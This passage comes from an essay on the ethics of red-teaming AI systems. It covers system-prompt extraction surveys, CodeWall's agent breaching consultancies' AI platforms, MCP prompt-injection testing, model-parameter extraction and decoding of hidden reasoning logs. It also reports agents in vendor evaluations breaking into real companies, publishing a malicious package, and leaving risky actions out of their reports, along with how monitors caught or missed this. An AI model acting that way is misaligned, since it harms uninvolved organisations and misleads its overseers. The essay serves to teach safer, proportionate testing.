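The argument holds for a question about the vendor's service, such as the student's. It does not settle what to do when the question is about builders' own mistakes or how many builders make them.

### What a survey can prove, and at what size

A tester cannot measure how common a weakness is by attacking one target. If the vendor's own assistant reveals its instructions, the student has learned little about the letting agency's assistant, because builders add text, files and tools that may make an assistant weaker or stronger. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tested this by running the same jailbreak prompts on custom GPTs and on eight of OpenAI's own models. A vendor can also blame one leaky chatbot on a careless builder, but a survey in which 98.8% of them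 leak is harder to dismiss.

This is a good reason to run a survey, but a weaker reason to run one this large. Wei and Xue could have estimated the same success rate to within about one percentage point by drawing 400 assistants at random. The other 9,600 extractions made the estimate more precise but didn't change what anyone should do about it.

The larger sample did help with rare cases. Only about 1% of the assistants resisted every direct attempt, so a sample of 400 would have contained about five of them, too few to learn what their builders had done right. The eight that collected unnecessary data were one in 1,250, so a sample of 400 would probably have missed them all.

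Testers can look for some rare cases without extracting any builder's instructions. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most popular custom GPTs by reading the privacy settings that the store displays to any visitor. It found that 91 of them used at least one outside service. Of the 109 outside domains involved, 92 had a privacy policy that opened, while others had a broken link or just a home page. Yan and colleagues did have to get round OpenAI's measures against automated browsing, but that burdened OpenAI, which runs the store, rather than the builders. The method cannot show whether an assistant would reveal its instructions, but it could narrow 10,000 candidates to the few worth a closer look. A tester could then ask those builders for permission.

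Builders could also volunteer for testing. Volunteers probably care more about security than other builders, so testing only them would understate the problem. A tester can reduce this bias by inviting a random sample and reporting how many declined. The vendor could also run the survey itself. OpenAI already stores every custom GPT's instructions, so its software could compare them with the assistant's replies without anyone reading either, and the company could publish the totals. Outsiders would then have to trust OpenAI's figures about its own service, which independent testing is meant to avoid.

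Testing replicas may be a better way to learn which defences work than surveying assistants other people built. A tester can build 50 assistants of her own that differ only in how their instructions forbid disclosure. Other people's assistants with longer warnings tend to differ in other ways too, so she cannot be sure what prevented disclosure.

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, show that testers can demonstrate a leak between customers without touching a stranger's system. They studied software that people use to run AI models on their own machines. On equipment they controlled, they set up two customers with separate keys and planted a marker in one customer's conversation. The other customer could restore that saved conversation in all 200 trials, and the model then repeated the marker in 126 of them.

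To gauge how much the flaw mattered in practice, Ibrahim and colleagues used a search engine that lists internet-connected machines. They found 1,221 reachable servers running llama.cpp, the program with the flaw, and attacked none of them. This meant they couldn't tell exactly how many were vulnerable, since the flaw appears only when the operator has turned on a setting that saves conversations. They could still prove that the flaw existed and show that the software was in real use.

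A survey of strangers' assistants is therefore easiest to defend when it is small, when its question is about what builders do, and when researchers cannot answer that question with replicas or public information. Wei and Xue's study was about what builders do, but it was far larger than its most quoted result required.

### When the builder is a large company

Some builders are more like vendors. A big company that runs an AI assistant for its own staff has engineers, lawyers and often a published policy for receiving reports of flaws. Testing the vendor's model cannot reveal mistakes in the company's own database, so a tester looking for them has to test the company's assistant.

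In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, pointed its AI agent at Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, within two hours the agent could read and alter the production database. CodeWall says 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were accessible. It emailed McKinsey the next day, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the day after that. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. McKinsey confirmed the flaw to The Stack and said its investigation found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

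It is unclear whether McKinsey had invited the test. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that his firm followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which in his view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) also describes the test as part of McKinsey's programme, which invites people to probe designated systems. But the security analyst Kiledjian could find no confirmation that Lilli was one of those systems (*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, 2026). Price says that McKinsey's staff corrected his draft and agreed on the publication date. This suggests that McKinsey was content with how he reported the flaw, but it doesn't show that McKinsey had allowed the test. Price asked for safe harbour when he reported the flaw, after the agent had been inside the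 database.

CodeWall emphasised that its agent had suggested the target. But Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to find high-profile organisations with published disclosure guidelines, so a person set the criteria and is responsible for the choice. Kiledjian argues that letting an AI system choose whom to attack raises serious questions about control and liability. The criteria were also incomplete. They were sensible for finding permission and getting publicity, but they didn't take account of who would be exposed. McKinsey's consultants used Lilli to discuss their clients' strategy, finances and acquisitions, and those clients had not consented to the test.

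Most of the arguments for sparing a hobbyist do not apply to McKinsey. It could fix the flaw and did, it may have invited the test, and it could survive the embarrassment. Price adds that McKinsey's own tools and hired testers had missed the problem for more than two years, which is a strong reason for outside testing. The remaining concern is harm to staff and clients, which depends on how much the agent read. Kiledjian criticises CodeWall for blurring the difference between data it could have reached, data it accessed and data it took away.

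CodeWall says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope. But by CodeWall's own account, the agent continued after live data began to appear, and later read individual employees' search histories. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American foreign-aid agency, has a stricter rule, which tells testers to stop once they have established that a flaw exists or have encountered any sensitive data. Under that rule, the test would probably have ended when the first real employee identifier appeared.

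CodeWall then targeted two of McKinsey's rivals. These choices are harder to defend, because CodeWall now knew what such systems were likely to contain. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports reaching employment data on hundreds of millions of people, which Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had licensed from other companies. BCG's current *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* forbid testers to access any third party's data and deny safe harbour to anyone who does. The terms may have been different in March 2026, but BCG could not have consented on behalf of those people under any version.

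At Bain, the third firm, CodeWall found 9,989 conversations with an AI chatbot, some of them by employees of Bain's clients. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reproduces three questions from these client employees with the companies' names blacked out, so CodeWall had read some of their messages. After the McKinsey test, CodeWall had a persuasive reason to ask Bain and BCG for permission. Either firm could have agreed without telling its engineers the date, which would have kept the test a surprise, and could have excluded its clients' conversations.

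The railway company Eurostar was a less risky target. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that the security firm Pen Test Partners examined Eurostar's public chatbot under the company's published disclosure programme. The testers bypassed its safeguards and extracted internal information about the system. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar says the chatbot had no connection to customer accounts, so the test could embarrass the company without exposing passengers' data.

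Even so, the published programme gave the testers little protection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar in mid-June and got no reply. After the firm made several more attempts, a Eurostar security executive suggested that continuing to draw attention to the flaws could look like blackmail.

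## Keeping users and bystanders out of the test

Permission and a well-chosen target don't protect everyone. Even if the letting agency in the invented example agrees to the student's test, the test could harm the agency's tenants and the vendor's other customers, because the assistant can change the booking calendar and runs on computers that also serve those customers.

### How a test reaches people outside it

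Testers harm third parties most obviously by reading their data, as when a reply contains a tenant's message. They can also learn private information without seeing any text. When Ibrahim and colleagues attacked AI software on their own equipment, they could tell from the speed of a reply whether the server had already processed a particular passage for another customer.

A test can also alter or slow a service that other people rely on. If the student's attack makes the agency's assistant cancel a viewing, a tenant may turn up to a locked door. If she sends thousands of automated queries, other customers may wait longer. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) imagine a company with a single server for card payments. An interruption would cost so much that the company forbids its testers to send the server any traffic.

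Testing for prompt injection by posting hostile instructions on a public page can harm bystanders. A stranger's AI assistant may read the instructions and follow them, even after the test is over.

An agent under test can act on outside systems, for example by sending emails, logging in to websites or publishing files, and the people affected won't know that a test is under way.

A tester can foresee some of these harms, including who might suffer them and how. The student can foresee that an assistant with access to a calendar may change it. She should rule that out in advance, for example by asking the agency for a copy of the assistant connected to an empty calendar. If she attacks the live assistant anyway, she is responsible for the cancelled viewing even though she never wanted it.

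A tester can't plan for an accident that nobody has thought of, so she also needs limits that work whatever goes wrong. These include a network connection that reaches only her own machines, a cap on the number of queries, and a person or program that watches the test and can stop it. Failing to foresee an accident is a weak excuse if ten minutes of checking would have revealed the danger, or if somebody has already published an account of the same accident.

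### Invented customers, harmless markers and pretend money

The safest way to test whether one customer can read another's data is to play both customers, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. For each trial, they gave the victim account a new random code, after checking that it did not already appear where they planned to look, and recorded which request it belonged to. If the code later appeared in the attacker's account, they knew that data had leaked and which conversation it came from.

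Exact markers like these also have an ethical advantage, because software can search for the code and discard everything else unread. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran no attacks between customers on production systems, which real customers use.

A tester can avoid exposing other customers' data by opening two accounts on the vendor's live product and using one to attack the other. This works only if she can aim the attack at her second account. Because her accounts share a server with other customers, some flaws may return whichever customer's data happens to come up. If she suspects a flaw of that kind, she should report the suspicion and let the vendor reproduce it on a private copy.

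Zhang and colleagues examined 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers, programs that connect an assistant to services such as GitHub, Slack and Google Workspace. They wanted to know whether text that an outsider writes on one of those services would reach the assistant intact, because any instructions hidden in it would get through too. Testing this directly would have meant leaving hostile instructions where other people's assistants could find them.

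The researchers ran the test in two stages. First they placed a canary (here, a meaningless code word) in a message or page they controlled on the real service, checked whether the tool delivered it, and then removed it. Then they ran the tool again and replaced the code word with hostile instructions, but only inside the copy of the server software running on their own computer. No outside service ever stored the instructions, so no stranger's assistant could read them.

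The method gives up a little evidence, such as whether Slack would have detected and blocked the hostile message. It still shows that an outsider's text gets through and that the tool passes hostile instructions on, which is enough to justify a report to whoever maintains the tool.

Even with this method, Zhang and colleagues did not attack a tool if the test required a destructive or irreversible action, or one that outsiders would see, such as publishing to a public index. They confirmed that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable. The other 82 include tools they chose not to attack and tools they couldn't run without a more expensive subscription, so the actual number of vulnerable tools may be higher.

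For tools too risky to attack, they suggest predicting the flaw from the tool's published description. Their program flagged 143 tools and caught 94 of the 95 confirmed cases. All 95 were tools the researchers could test safely, so nobody knows whether prediction works well enough on the rest to replace testing. Human evaluators who read the flagged tools' source code judged 35 of the 143 predicted attacks implausible. A prediction like this is a good reason to write privately to the maintainer or ask for a test copy, but it is too weak to support a public claim that a particular tool is unsafe.

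*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) used fixtures, which are invented records or services that stand in for real ones, to study agents whose actions need approval. One program checks the action that the agent requests, and a second carries it out. If they interpret the request differently, the first may approve something harmless while the second does something else. In one demonstration, the first program approved the cancellation of a user's own airline reservation, and the second cancelled another customer's.

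The researchers invented the other customer, as well as a secret and a refunded payment in their other demonstrations. The programs that misread the request were real, so the experiment showed a real flaw without anyone losing a flight. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used only their own accounts and machines, and read the AI providers' terms before starting. They also surveyed the tools that real services offer to agents, reading only the public descriptions and sending requests slowly to avoid burdening the services.

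Test fixtures can't show that a particular airline is vulnerable. But Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz identified three products in use whose checks and actions interpreted requests differently, and reported all three without attacking any third party's account or service. Testers can therefore learn a lot about real products before they need to involve a real customer.

### When an agent wanders off

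Testing with invented customers protects real people only if the agent deals with no one else. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) studied what agents do when an ordinary error interrupts an ordinary task, with no attacker or hostile text involved.

In an early trial, the researchers asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to read a nonexistent text file on a researcher's website. The agent tried other addresses on the site, then searched for the file through a web archive and through search engines, which temporarily blocked it. It then found the researcher's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and read every text file there. One of the files was a well-known AI safety test that includes requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account the agent was using and notified the billing contact. The university's administration and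 campus security eventually became involved.

Although nobody could have predicted that sequence of events, Jha and colleagues could have foreseen that an agent with open internet access might go somewhere they hadn't planned. It read the files of a researcher who had no part in their study.

They dropped the website from the study. In the main experiments, they gave the agents copies of ten other researchers' home pages, stored on the team's own system, so that repeated requests would not reach the real sites. They also replaced the email tool with a simulation. In the GPT-5 runs, they counted 192 cases in which an agent contacted outsiders, or prepared to, without authorisation. One agent that couldn't download a dataset found the website owner's email address in his or her CV and wrote to ask for the data, and the owner would have received the message if the email tool had been working.

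Prompted by peer reviewers, Jha and colleagues audited every outbound connection in the runs where an agent had behaved unsafely. The agents had most often visited GitHub, Bing and the Internet Archive, and the audit found no unauthorised contact with outsiders. That is reassuring, but checking connections during the experiment could also have allowed the team to stop any harm, which a later audit cannot do.

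To find out what an agent did to other people's systems, a tester has to look at the network log, because the agent's own report isn't reliable. Jha and colleagues simulated errors in 2,000 runs, and in about 65% of them the agent did at least one thing that they rated as a medium or high risk. The agents' final reports left out 41% of the risky actions that the agents had successfully carried out.

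The main experiments also left one group of bystanders, the researchers whose home pages were used, partly exposed. The agents saw copies of the ten pages but could still look up the researchers by name on the rest of the internet. Jha and colleagues explain that they could not copy the whole internet and did not want to fill public sites with invented profiles. They removed identifying details before publishing anything. They were right to avoid invented profiles, since a fake person on a professional networking site can mislead real people. But they needed only ten home pages, so they could have asked ten researchers for permission or used pages of their own. The code they have since released uses their own websites as targets and blocks outbound connections unless the user turns them on.

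### Break-ins during vendors' own tests

In 2026, agents that were better at hacking did much more damage in a similar way. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic was measuring how well the models could hack, not red-teaming a live product, but the organisations had no part in the test, just as the letting agency's tenants have no part in the student's.

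The same outside firm had built all four exercises. In each one, Claude had to break into an invented company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude was also running without the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions, because they would have interfered with the measurement.

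Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) names the firm as Irregular and describes most of the damage. In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real company's website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database of several hundred rows of live data. The September assessment adds that the model downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. In its written reasoning, the model identified the company as real but concluded that it must be part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name.

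In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to enter its database. The company, which was never a target, was harmed only because the package was public.

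An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the system was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various earlier points, the model usually carried on with the attack. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

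The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic hadn't either until it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July. That search missed the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Google and Meta broke into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) says that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three websites in May, treating them as part of its test. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says that Google has confirmed the break-ins and that Gemini reportedly took no information.

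Meta's model may have done more harm. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed a company's internal systems. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, Meta said only that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Meta attributed the internet access to a configuration error by Irregular.

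Two other cases show that closing the connection properly would not have been enough. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The agent then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

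Much of the harm in the tests that Irregular built was foreseeable. A web search would have shown that the invented company shared its name with a real one, and somebody could have checked the internet connection before each run. Anthropic acknowledged in its July account that such a check, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

That account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that judgement. By then, Anthropic had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames both the open connection and two faults in the models, which interpreted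 evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so a tester can't rely on a better model to protect bystanders.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made after pausing its tests. Exercises now run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. Before the real runs, the model tries to escape the test environment under close human supervision so that people can find the gaps. The tester also confirms that the exercise can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere, much as the agent in *Agent Meltdowns* did when its file was missing.

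The instructions must now list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the second may be false. A model that discovers it does have access may conclude that the internet it has reached is a simulation. Some evidence suggests that stating the limits helps. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

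A monitor also watches each run, ends it if the model goes outside the limits, and alerts a person. Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen caught the break-ins reliably. Another type, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. These tests used known incidents, so they don't show how well the monitors would handle a new kind of accident. They suggest that a monitor should check which systems an agent contacts as well as its explanation.

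Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The companies whose systems the models entered had no say in these arrangements. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argues that such errors are unacceptable when so much is at stake, and calls for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Bystanders can't negotiate precautions for tests they don't know about, which is a good reason to set some of them by law.

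A student has no team to build a monitor, but she can apply the same ideas on a small scale. She can give the agent a new account with no saved passwords, allow it to contact only a short list of addresses, check that every invented name and email address is unused, and watch the log during the first few runs.

### A stranger's conversation on the screen

Suppose the vendor has given the student written permission to attack its assistant. She asks it for its hidden instructions, and the reply contains what looks like someone else's conversation. In it, a man describes the side effects of a drug and asks whether he has to tell his employer.

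She should stop reading as soon as she realises what it is. She should not scroll to the end or repeat the request to see whether another conversation appears, and she should stop any automated queries still running. Models can invent convincing conversations, but she shouldn't search for the man's name or his employer's to find out whether he exists, because treating him as real does little harm even if he isn't.

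A vendor's permission to test its product doesn't cover a person whose conversation appears in it, because the vendor can consent only to an attack on its own product. A tester who keeps reading the conversation because it appeared inside an authorised target makes the same mistake as Claude Opus 4.7, which treated a real company as a permitted target because the company was reachable from the exercise.

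The vendor might point out that its terms, which the man accepted, allow staff and contractors to look at conversations for security purposes. That would give the student a better excuse for what she has already seen. But such terms exist to let people fix leaks, and she can report this one without reading any further.

She should write down what the vendor needs to trace the leak: the time, the account she used, her exact request, and a short description such as "apparently another user's conversation about his health". She shouldn't copy his words into her notes or take a screenshot. If her software saved the reply automatically, she should make sure nobody else can open the file, tell the vendor it exists, and agree with the vendor on when to delete it.

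The student should report the leak privately on the same day, even if her study is half finished, because other customers may be seeing strangers' conversations too. The vendor can use the time and the account to search its logs for the source, and can then tell the man what happened. She should not contact him herself, since she would probably have to read more to work out who he is. If what she has already seen suggests that someone's life is in immediate danger, however, she should tell the vendor at once, and call the emergency services if she knows enough for them to act.

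A tester who has glimpsed one stranger's conversation may worry that it won't convince the vendor. The vendor could dismiss it as the model's invention and leave the flaw open, which might harm more people than collecting ten conversations as proof would have. The worry is serious, because vendors do sometimes ignore reports, as Eurostar did at first. But if she can aim the attack at a second account of her own, she can plant a marker there and try to retrieve it. If she can't, she will have to send a weaker report and press the vendor to check its logs, which can settle the matter without her seeing anyone else's data. If the vendor doesn't respond, she may be justified in telling someone else about the flaw, but not in reading more strangers' conversations.

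The tester should not resume until the vendor has fixed the leak or given her a copy of the product that contains only invented customer data.

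## How much to extract and when to delete it

A tester who comes across a stranger's conversation should stop reading it. Where she should stop is less clear when the attack produces the material she was looking for. If the doctoral student can extract the first two sentences of an assistant's hidden instructions, she can probably extract the rest. She then has to decide whether she needs the rest and how long to keep it.

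### Proof of a flaw and full exploitation

Proving a flaw means showing just enough to convince the people who can fix it that it is real, and to give them a fair idea of how serious it is. Full exploitation means taking everything the flaw gives access to. Two sentences of the hidden instructions are probably enough proof, because the vendor can quickly compare them with the original. Taking the whole text would be full exploitation and, if the text belongs to the letting agency, would include the password to the booking calendar, which the student doesn't need.

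Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more data than the purpose requires. It applies both when a red-teamer decides what to extract and when she decides what to keep.

Testers have understandable reasons to extract more than they need to prove a flaw. Vendors deal with serious flaws first, and a small demonstration can make a flaw look trivial. A paper's referees may ask how the student knows the assistant would have revealed everything. A two-sentence extract also won't show whether there is a password further down. But she can write in her report that she stopped on purpose and ask the vendor to check the rest of the text for credentials, which it can do without her reading it first.

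### Necessity and proportionality

Dutch and Belgian rules for ethical hackers require their actions to be both necessary and proportionate. An action is necessary if nothing less intrusive would have proved the flaw as well, and proportionate if the finding matters enough to justify the intrusion. An action can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, opening a real patient's file might be the only way to prove that a clinic's chatbot misspells surnames, but the fault is too minor to justify opening the file.

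*Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a guideline from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, says testers should do no more than they need to demonstrate a flaw. Dutch prosecutors deciding whether to pursue a tester consider whether she served an important public interest, acted disproportionately or could have used a less drastic method. Dutch lawyers call the last consideration "subsidiarity".

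The guideline reprints some sample policies. In the one from Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, a tester who gets into a database need only show a list of its tables, or perhaps the first record in one. Someone who can alter the group's home page should add a single uncontroversial word. The Government of the Netherlands' *Responsible disclosure* rules forbid testers to copy data from its systems and suggest a directory listing instead. Such lists are good evidence because an outsider could not normally produce them, and they reveal little about anybody. Chatbot testers rarely have an equivalent. They often can't tell what a reply contains until they read it, so they have to limit what they ask for.

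The security firm Fox-IT promises in its sample policy to investigate any suspicion of a flaw, even without proof. A company that makes this promise will waste some time on weak reports, but its testers have no reason to download anything.

In 2013 a Dutch court applied these ideas to Henk Krol, a journalist who had by then become a member of parliament. A patient of a medical laboratory had overheard a login and password from a staff member and passed them to Krol, who used them to download several people's medical files. He showed the laboratory redacted copies and also opened records again on air at a local television station. According to The Register's *Dutch MP must cough €750 for hacking into medical lab* (2013), the court partly accepted that he had served the public interest. It still fined him €750 because he had opened a "disproportionate" number of records, gone "further than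 necessary" and given the laboratory too little time to fix the problem. The Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2020), a collection of examples from the Dutch prosecution service, lists the case under "not proportionate and subsidiary".

Krol probably could have used a less intrusive proof. The patient who gave him the password could have let him open only that patient's own file, which would have been enough to show that the password worked. Redacting the copies afterwards protected the other patients from the laboratory's staff and the viewers, but not from Krol.

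A Belgian act of April 2024 sets similar limits. It protects testers from criminal and civil liability if, among other conditions, they do only what is necessary and proportionate to find and report a flaw. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, which receives the reports, tells testers to go no further if they can demonstrate the flaw on a small scale. Copying data may be acceptable, depending on the context, but installing malware, stealing passwords and deleting data may not be. CodeWall's agent would have had trouble meeting these conditions because it kept exploring McKinsey's database after live data appeared.

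The law firm DLA Piper (2023) objected that an earlier version of the Belgian rules left the meaning of "necessary" and "proportionate" unclear. The Centre's lists of examples help, but the courts have the final say on whether a tester met the conditions. The protection also covers only systems located in Belgium, so it does little for a Belgian who attacks a chatbot running on American servers.

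### One number from gpt-3.5-turbo

One attack on a vendor's parameters stayed close to these limits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a customer could recover exact parameters from a commercial language model through its ordinary programming interface. Nicholas Carlini also led the GPT-2 study.

They targeted the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state, a list of numbers, into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The length of that list is the model's width, and it gives an idea of the model's total size, which vendors tend to keep secret. In a model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, the last layer has about 51 million parameters, while the width is a single number.

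The researchers began with six models that anyone can download, and recovered the width to within one in five of the six cases. Then, with OpenAI's approval, they attacked five of the company's commercial models, and took less from the more valuable ones. From ada and babbage, two small older models, they extracted the whole last layer for under $20. From babbage-002 and two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they took only the width. They estimated that the whole layer would cost under $2,000 for one version of gpt-3.5-turbo and about $8,000 for the other, and wrote that they had not run this extraction in order "to preserve security of the weights". (A sentence elsewhere in the paper says that the full extraction worked on all five models, but the table of results marks it as not implemented for these three.)

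OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. They left it out but published the other three because OpenAI had retired those models by then. They also deleted all the data from the attack.

Most of what the researchers took was necessary. If they hadn't extracted a complete layer from at least one live model, OpenAI could have replied that the method worked only in a laboratory. Extracting a second layer is harder to justify, though it gave them another point from which to estimate the price for larger models. After that, the width of gpt-3.5-turbo was enough to show that a current model had the same weakness. Extracting its whole layer would have taken about ten times as many queries and given the researchers a copy of something valuable, without changing their conclusion. Their estimate that this would cost $2,000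 could be wrong by a factor of two, but OpenAI would have had the same reason to act at $4,000.

Proportionality is harder to judge, because Carlini and colleagues conceded that learning the layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences. But the test produced the first precise information anyone had taken from a deployed model of this kind, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack also involved no customer data. Because the intrusion was small and the company had agreed to it, the finding did not have to be major to justify it.

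Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to care about deletion, because a rival's employees had held part of its models.

Eric Wallace, one of Carlini's co-authors, worked at OpenAI. Carlini and colleagues don't say how they obtained the company's approval, but a colleague who works there knows whom to ask and can vouch for the rest of the team. A doctoral student with no such contact might not get an answer. The researchers report that the five OpenAI models were the only commercial ones for which they could get permission in advance, although Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness.

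An outsider can copy much of Carlini and colleagues' restraint without an insider's help. She can work out the method on downloadable models, then write to the vendor that its interface seems to have the same weakness. The vendor knows its own model's width and can check within a day. Her paper would be weaker, because its claim about commercial models would depend on the vendor's willingness to confirm it. She also can't copy the permission they had. Microsoft's bounty rules leave room for a stranger to ask for explicit permission to extract model weights, but vendors could make such requests realistic by publishing their conditions and a deadline for deciding. Carlini and colleagues mention that another team found the same flaw at about the same time, so vendors can't assume that everyone able to find such flaws already knows someone on the staff.

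### Working copies of two embedding models

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) went as far as building working copies of two commercial embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find other passages with a similar meaning. They trained the copies on the models' ordinary paid-for output, for under $300 including computing. On searches of the same kind of text used in training, the copy of Cohere's model scored 71.4, against 71.1 for the original, and the copy of OpenAI's scored 68.6, against 71.7. The copies did noticeably worse on a wider range of searches.

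The researchers' own results suggest that they could have proved the point against Cohere with much less data. A copy made from 100,000 pieces of text, instead of 8.7 million, scored 67.5, about 95% of the original's score with just over 1% of the data. Against OpenAI, the smaller copy scored only 59.4, and the company might reasonably have argued that nobody would bother to steal a model that weak. The larger extraction was therefore easier to justify for OpenAI's model than for Cohere's.

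Tamber and colleagues also trained one model on the combined output of both companies' products, and it scored better on average than a copy of either one alone. This is an interesting result about how to build embedding models, but it wasn't needed to warn either company that its product could leak.

They told both companies more than a month before publishing, but do not mention getting approval beforehand. They withheld the copies and the training code from the public, but offered researchers access on request. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, deleted what they had extracted. The offer helps anyone who wants to study defences, but it leaves copies of two companies' products on a university's computers, and each request may create another. Protection also depends on how carefully the team checks who is asking, and they do not describe any checks. Since a copy costs under $300 to make,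 they could have deleted the models and kept only the code. A researcher with a good reason, and preferably the vendor's agreement, could then have rebuilt one.

### Hidden reasoning in public session logs

The companies could at least respond to a warning about their own models, but the people whose secrets researchers extracted in August 2026 did not know anyone was looking.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Vendors hide this text from users but send it to the user's software in encrypted blocks. Some developers publish session logs that still contain these blocks, which the developers can't read themselves. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found a flaw that let them read blocks from other people's sessions. They decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public sessions and found 367 pieces of personal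 information and 182 credentials.

Much of the personal information was invented, because some sessions were tests in which an agent books a flight or fills in a form for an imaginary person. The credentials are more worrying. Sessions from ordinary users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Overall, 328 sessions, or 4.9%, leaked something. Agents often repeated secrets in their hidden reasoning when a user asked them to clean up a session before sharing it.

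The researchers could have proved the flaw without strangers' logs. They had already decoded blocks from their own sessions, and could have planted a fake password in one account and recovered it from another. The sessions with invented characters would have been enough to show that personal details end up in the blocks. The researchers did need other people's logs to show that developers had already published real secrets without knowing it. This is worth showing because a vendor may treat a flaw as theoretical until somebody finds someone it has affected.

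A random sample of 400 sessions would have been enough to support that claim. The researchers would have decoded about 19,000 blocks and found leaks in about 20 sessions, which gives an estimate of 5%, plus or minus two percentage points.

A better argument for decoding everything is that each extra session might reveal one more person whose password is exposed and who would want to know, but this works only if somebody tells them. Panfilov and colleagues write that they deleted all the recovered secrets immediately after software had classified and counted them. They reported the flaw to the vendors, to Microsoft (which owns GitHub, where some of the logs were) and to Hugging Face, and shared preliminary findings so that these companies could reduce the risk to users. They do not mention writing to any of the secrets' owners directly.

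If those findings listed the affected logs, GitHub and Hugging Face could still warn the owners by contacting the people who had posted them. If the findings contained only totals, nobody could find the owners without decoding the logs again, which the researchers could no longer do after reporting the flaw. Closing the flaw also doesn't help someone whose password a thief has already taken. Of the 704 private items found for ordinary users, only 64 were entirely missing from the visible part of the log. Fixing the encryption does nothing about the other 640, which anyone could already read at least in part.

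The researchers could have deleted every secret. To warn people, they could have kept just the address of each log, the position of the block and a label such as "password". An owner who received these details would know which session to take down and which credentials to change.

The account of the deletion is also too simple. The paper includes partly masked examples of real keys, so at least some of the recovered text was kept after the counting.

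### What deletion has to cover

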